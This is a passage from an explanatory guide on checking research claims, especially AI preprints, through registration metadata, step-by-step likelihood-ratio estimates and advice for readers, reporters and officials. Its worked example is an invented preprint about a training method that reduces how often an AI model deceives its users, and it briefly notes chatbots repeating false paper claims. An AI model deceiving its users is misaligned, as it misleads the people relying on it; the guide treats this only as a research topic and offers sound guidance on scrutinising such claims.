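In April 2026, Crossref and DataCite, the two main registration agencies for research, published a joint guide, *Why metadata matters for research integrity and how to contribute*. Amdekar, Chen and colleagues' page about the guide, *Metadata for research integrity* (2026), lists 14 kinds of information that can help people assess research. Several of them speed up the checks above.

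| Part of the record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Record type | Whether the item is a preprint, an article or a dataset |
| Dates and versions | When the work appeared and whether it has changed |
| Relationships | A published article that grew out of a preprint, or the data behind it |
| Peer reviews | When and how somebody reviewed the work |
| Affiliations and funders | Possible conflicts of interest |
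| Retractions and corrections | Whether the publisher has withdrawn or amended the work |

Anyone can look up these records for free, but they need careful reading. Crossref's page lists the guide's publication date as 1 April 2026, while its Zenodo record lists 22 April. The difference may be innocent, but anyone relying on the date would have to find out what each one refers to. Records may also be incomplete, so an empty funder field doesn't show that a paper had no funder. FoSci's *The Domino Effect of Faulty Metadata* warns that when Crossref's record lacks an author's affiliation, services such as OpenAlex try to fill the gap, and any mistake can spread from there.

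Crossref members can now mark a preprint as "withdrawn" or "removed" in its record, according to *Supporting discoverability and research integrity with best metadata practices* (Amdekar, 2026). Literature tools could use this to warn people who never visit the preprint's landing page. It won't directly help with arXiv papers, because arXiv registers its DOIs with DataCite.

### An invented paper, check by check

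The following example is entirely invented. Two authors report in an arXiv preprint that a new training method halves how often an AI model deceives its users. The issue is whether the result holds for questions unlike those used in training.

As in the earlier example, the reader starts by giving the claim a 20 per cent chance of being sound, or odds of 0.25. The reader then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each finding.

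| Check | What the reader finds | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI and title | The link works and the title matches | 1 | 20% |
| Type and date | A preprint from March, with one later version | 1 | 20% |
| Reviewed version | The conference lists it under a workshop, not the main programme | 1.5 | 27% |
| Authors | Both are real, but one part-owns a company that sells the method | 0.8 | 23% |
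| Criticism | A researcher's blog post says many test questions resemble the training questions | 0.5 | 13% |
| Data and code | The authors have released everything, including the exact model version | 2 | 23% |
| Reproduction | An unconnected group finds a similar effect with new questions | 10 | 75% |

Passing the first two checks leaves the odds as they were, though failing them would have changed the odds a lot. After six checks the reader is only slightly more confident than at the start. Most of the increase in confidence comes from the reproduction that follows.

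The ratio of 10 comes from assuming that such a test succeeds for 80 per cent of sound claims and 8 per cent of unsound ones. If the other group had found no effect, the ratio would have been 20/92, or about 0.22, and the chance that the claim is sound would have fallen from 23 to 6 per cent. The new questions also resolve the blogger's objection, so a reader could reasonably use a ratio higher than 10.

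Another reader might choose different ratios or a different starting point. Together, the findings multiply the odds by 12, so a reader who started at 10 per cent would end at 57 per cent, and one who started at 40 per cent would end at 89 per cent. These figures are too rough to quote and are useful mainly for deciding which check to spend time on.

### A member of the public with five minutes

A reader with five minutes should change the order and look for a reproduction early, because it is worth much more than the other findings. The reader can spend one minute opening the link to see whether the page is labelled "preprint", two minutes searching for the title together with "replication" or "criticism", and two minutes finding out who the authors work for.

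For the invented paper, this search might find the blog post, the company and the second group's result. If it finds nothing, the reader can fairly conclude that one team has reported something and nobody else seems to have checked it yet. The reader can leave the question open, since few people have to judge a new training method on the day they hear of it.

### A journalist on deadline

Most readers don't know what "preprint" means, so a reporter should explain what review the paper hasn't had yet. For the invented paper, a reporter could write: "The researchers posted their paper online in March. It has appeared at a conference workshop, but specialists have not yet reviewed it for a journal or a main conference programme. One of the authors part-owns a company that sells the method." If the second group has finished its work, the reporter should say so in the next sentence, and the headline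 has to be as careful as the story.

An outside expert should know the method, have no stake in the result and not be a recent co-author. It helps to send the paper in advance and ask narrow questions, such as whether the expert has read the methods section, whether the authors tested what they say they tested, and how the result is most likely to be wrong. A reporter could have asked the two economists who praised the MIT materials study whether they had seen the raw data or spoken to the company.

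*Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes a case where such questions would have helped. In 2023, major news outlets covered a preprint reporting that ChatGPT had got worse over time, in some tasks dramatically. Other researchers pointed out that the model had started to put extra text around its code, and that removing that text improved its coding performance. An expert who looked at a few of the answers might have noticed this before publication.

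The reporter should also mention who gains from the result. The same article describes a preprint in which researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. The preprint had 1,183 citations within about nine months. Readers should know about Microsoft's investment, although it doesn't make the finding wrong.

### A policymaker who has to show the evidence

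An official may have to defend a decision years later, so each source needs a written entry. The entry for the invented paper could look like this:

| Item to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim relied on | The method halves deception on new questions |
| Version | arXiv, version 2, with the date and DOI |
| Review status | Workshop review only |
| Reproduction | One unconnected group, new questions, similar result |
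| Conflicts of interest | One author part-owns a company that sells the method |
| Next check | Three months from now, and before publication |

The last item matters because papers change after people cite them. Officials who had cited the MIT materials study could have found the university's statement by searching again two months later.

The official may have to check a preprint for conflicts of interest, because journals routinely require authors to declare them and preprint servers may not. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* adds that proof of ethics approval can be missing for the same reason. It also rightly points out that policymakers sometimes have to choose between uncertain evidence and none. A cheap or reversible step, such as paying another group to repeat the experiment, needs much less evidence than a law does, so an unreviewed paper can be enough to justify it.

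A simple yes or no for peer review would describe some important sources badly, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). It has 92 authors, a British government report number and an arXiv page with a DOI. According to that page, arXiv received the only version on 24 February 2026, and independent experts had full discretion over the content. No journal published the report, but its acknowledgements list reviewers from civil society and industry, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. A useful entry would identify the reviewers and note that some came from industry.

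Outside comments on a long report don't amount to a review of every paper it cites. An official who takes a figure from the report should follow the reference and make a separate entry for the original, which may be an unreviewed preprint or a company's account of its own model. This is necessary even when the report has distinguished contributors. Those listed for the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), include Daron Acemoglu, who praised the MIT materials study and later helped to expose it.

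### What AI tools can do, and what people still have to do

AI tools can do much of the searching. A chatbot with web access can open a DOI, compare titles, list the versions of a preprint and look for the authors on their employers' websites. Registration agencies publish machine-readable records, so a program can do the same for hundreds of references at once. These records include corrections and retractions, according to Science Editor. AI agents can also download a paper's code, run it and compare the output with the published numbers, which used to take a specialist days.

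It is best to ask a chatbot for one fact at a time, with a link, and then open the link. A person can verify the answer to "Has a journal retracted this paper?" on the journal's website. If asked "Is this paper right?", the chatbot may repeat the paper's claims, as several did with bixonimania. Even the answers to narrow questions need checking, since every tool in the 2025 test of retracted papers made mistakes, and reference checkers often flag genuine works.

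A person still has to decide whether the experiment supports the claim. An agent might have repeated the Fudan experiment, for example, but that wouldn't have settled whether the result crosses a "red line". AI tools can set out the arguments, but an official who acts on the answer is responsible for it.

Some evidence isn't online at all. To check the MIT materials study, reporters had to ask the companies.
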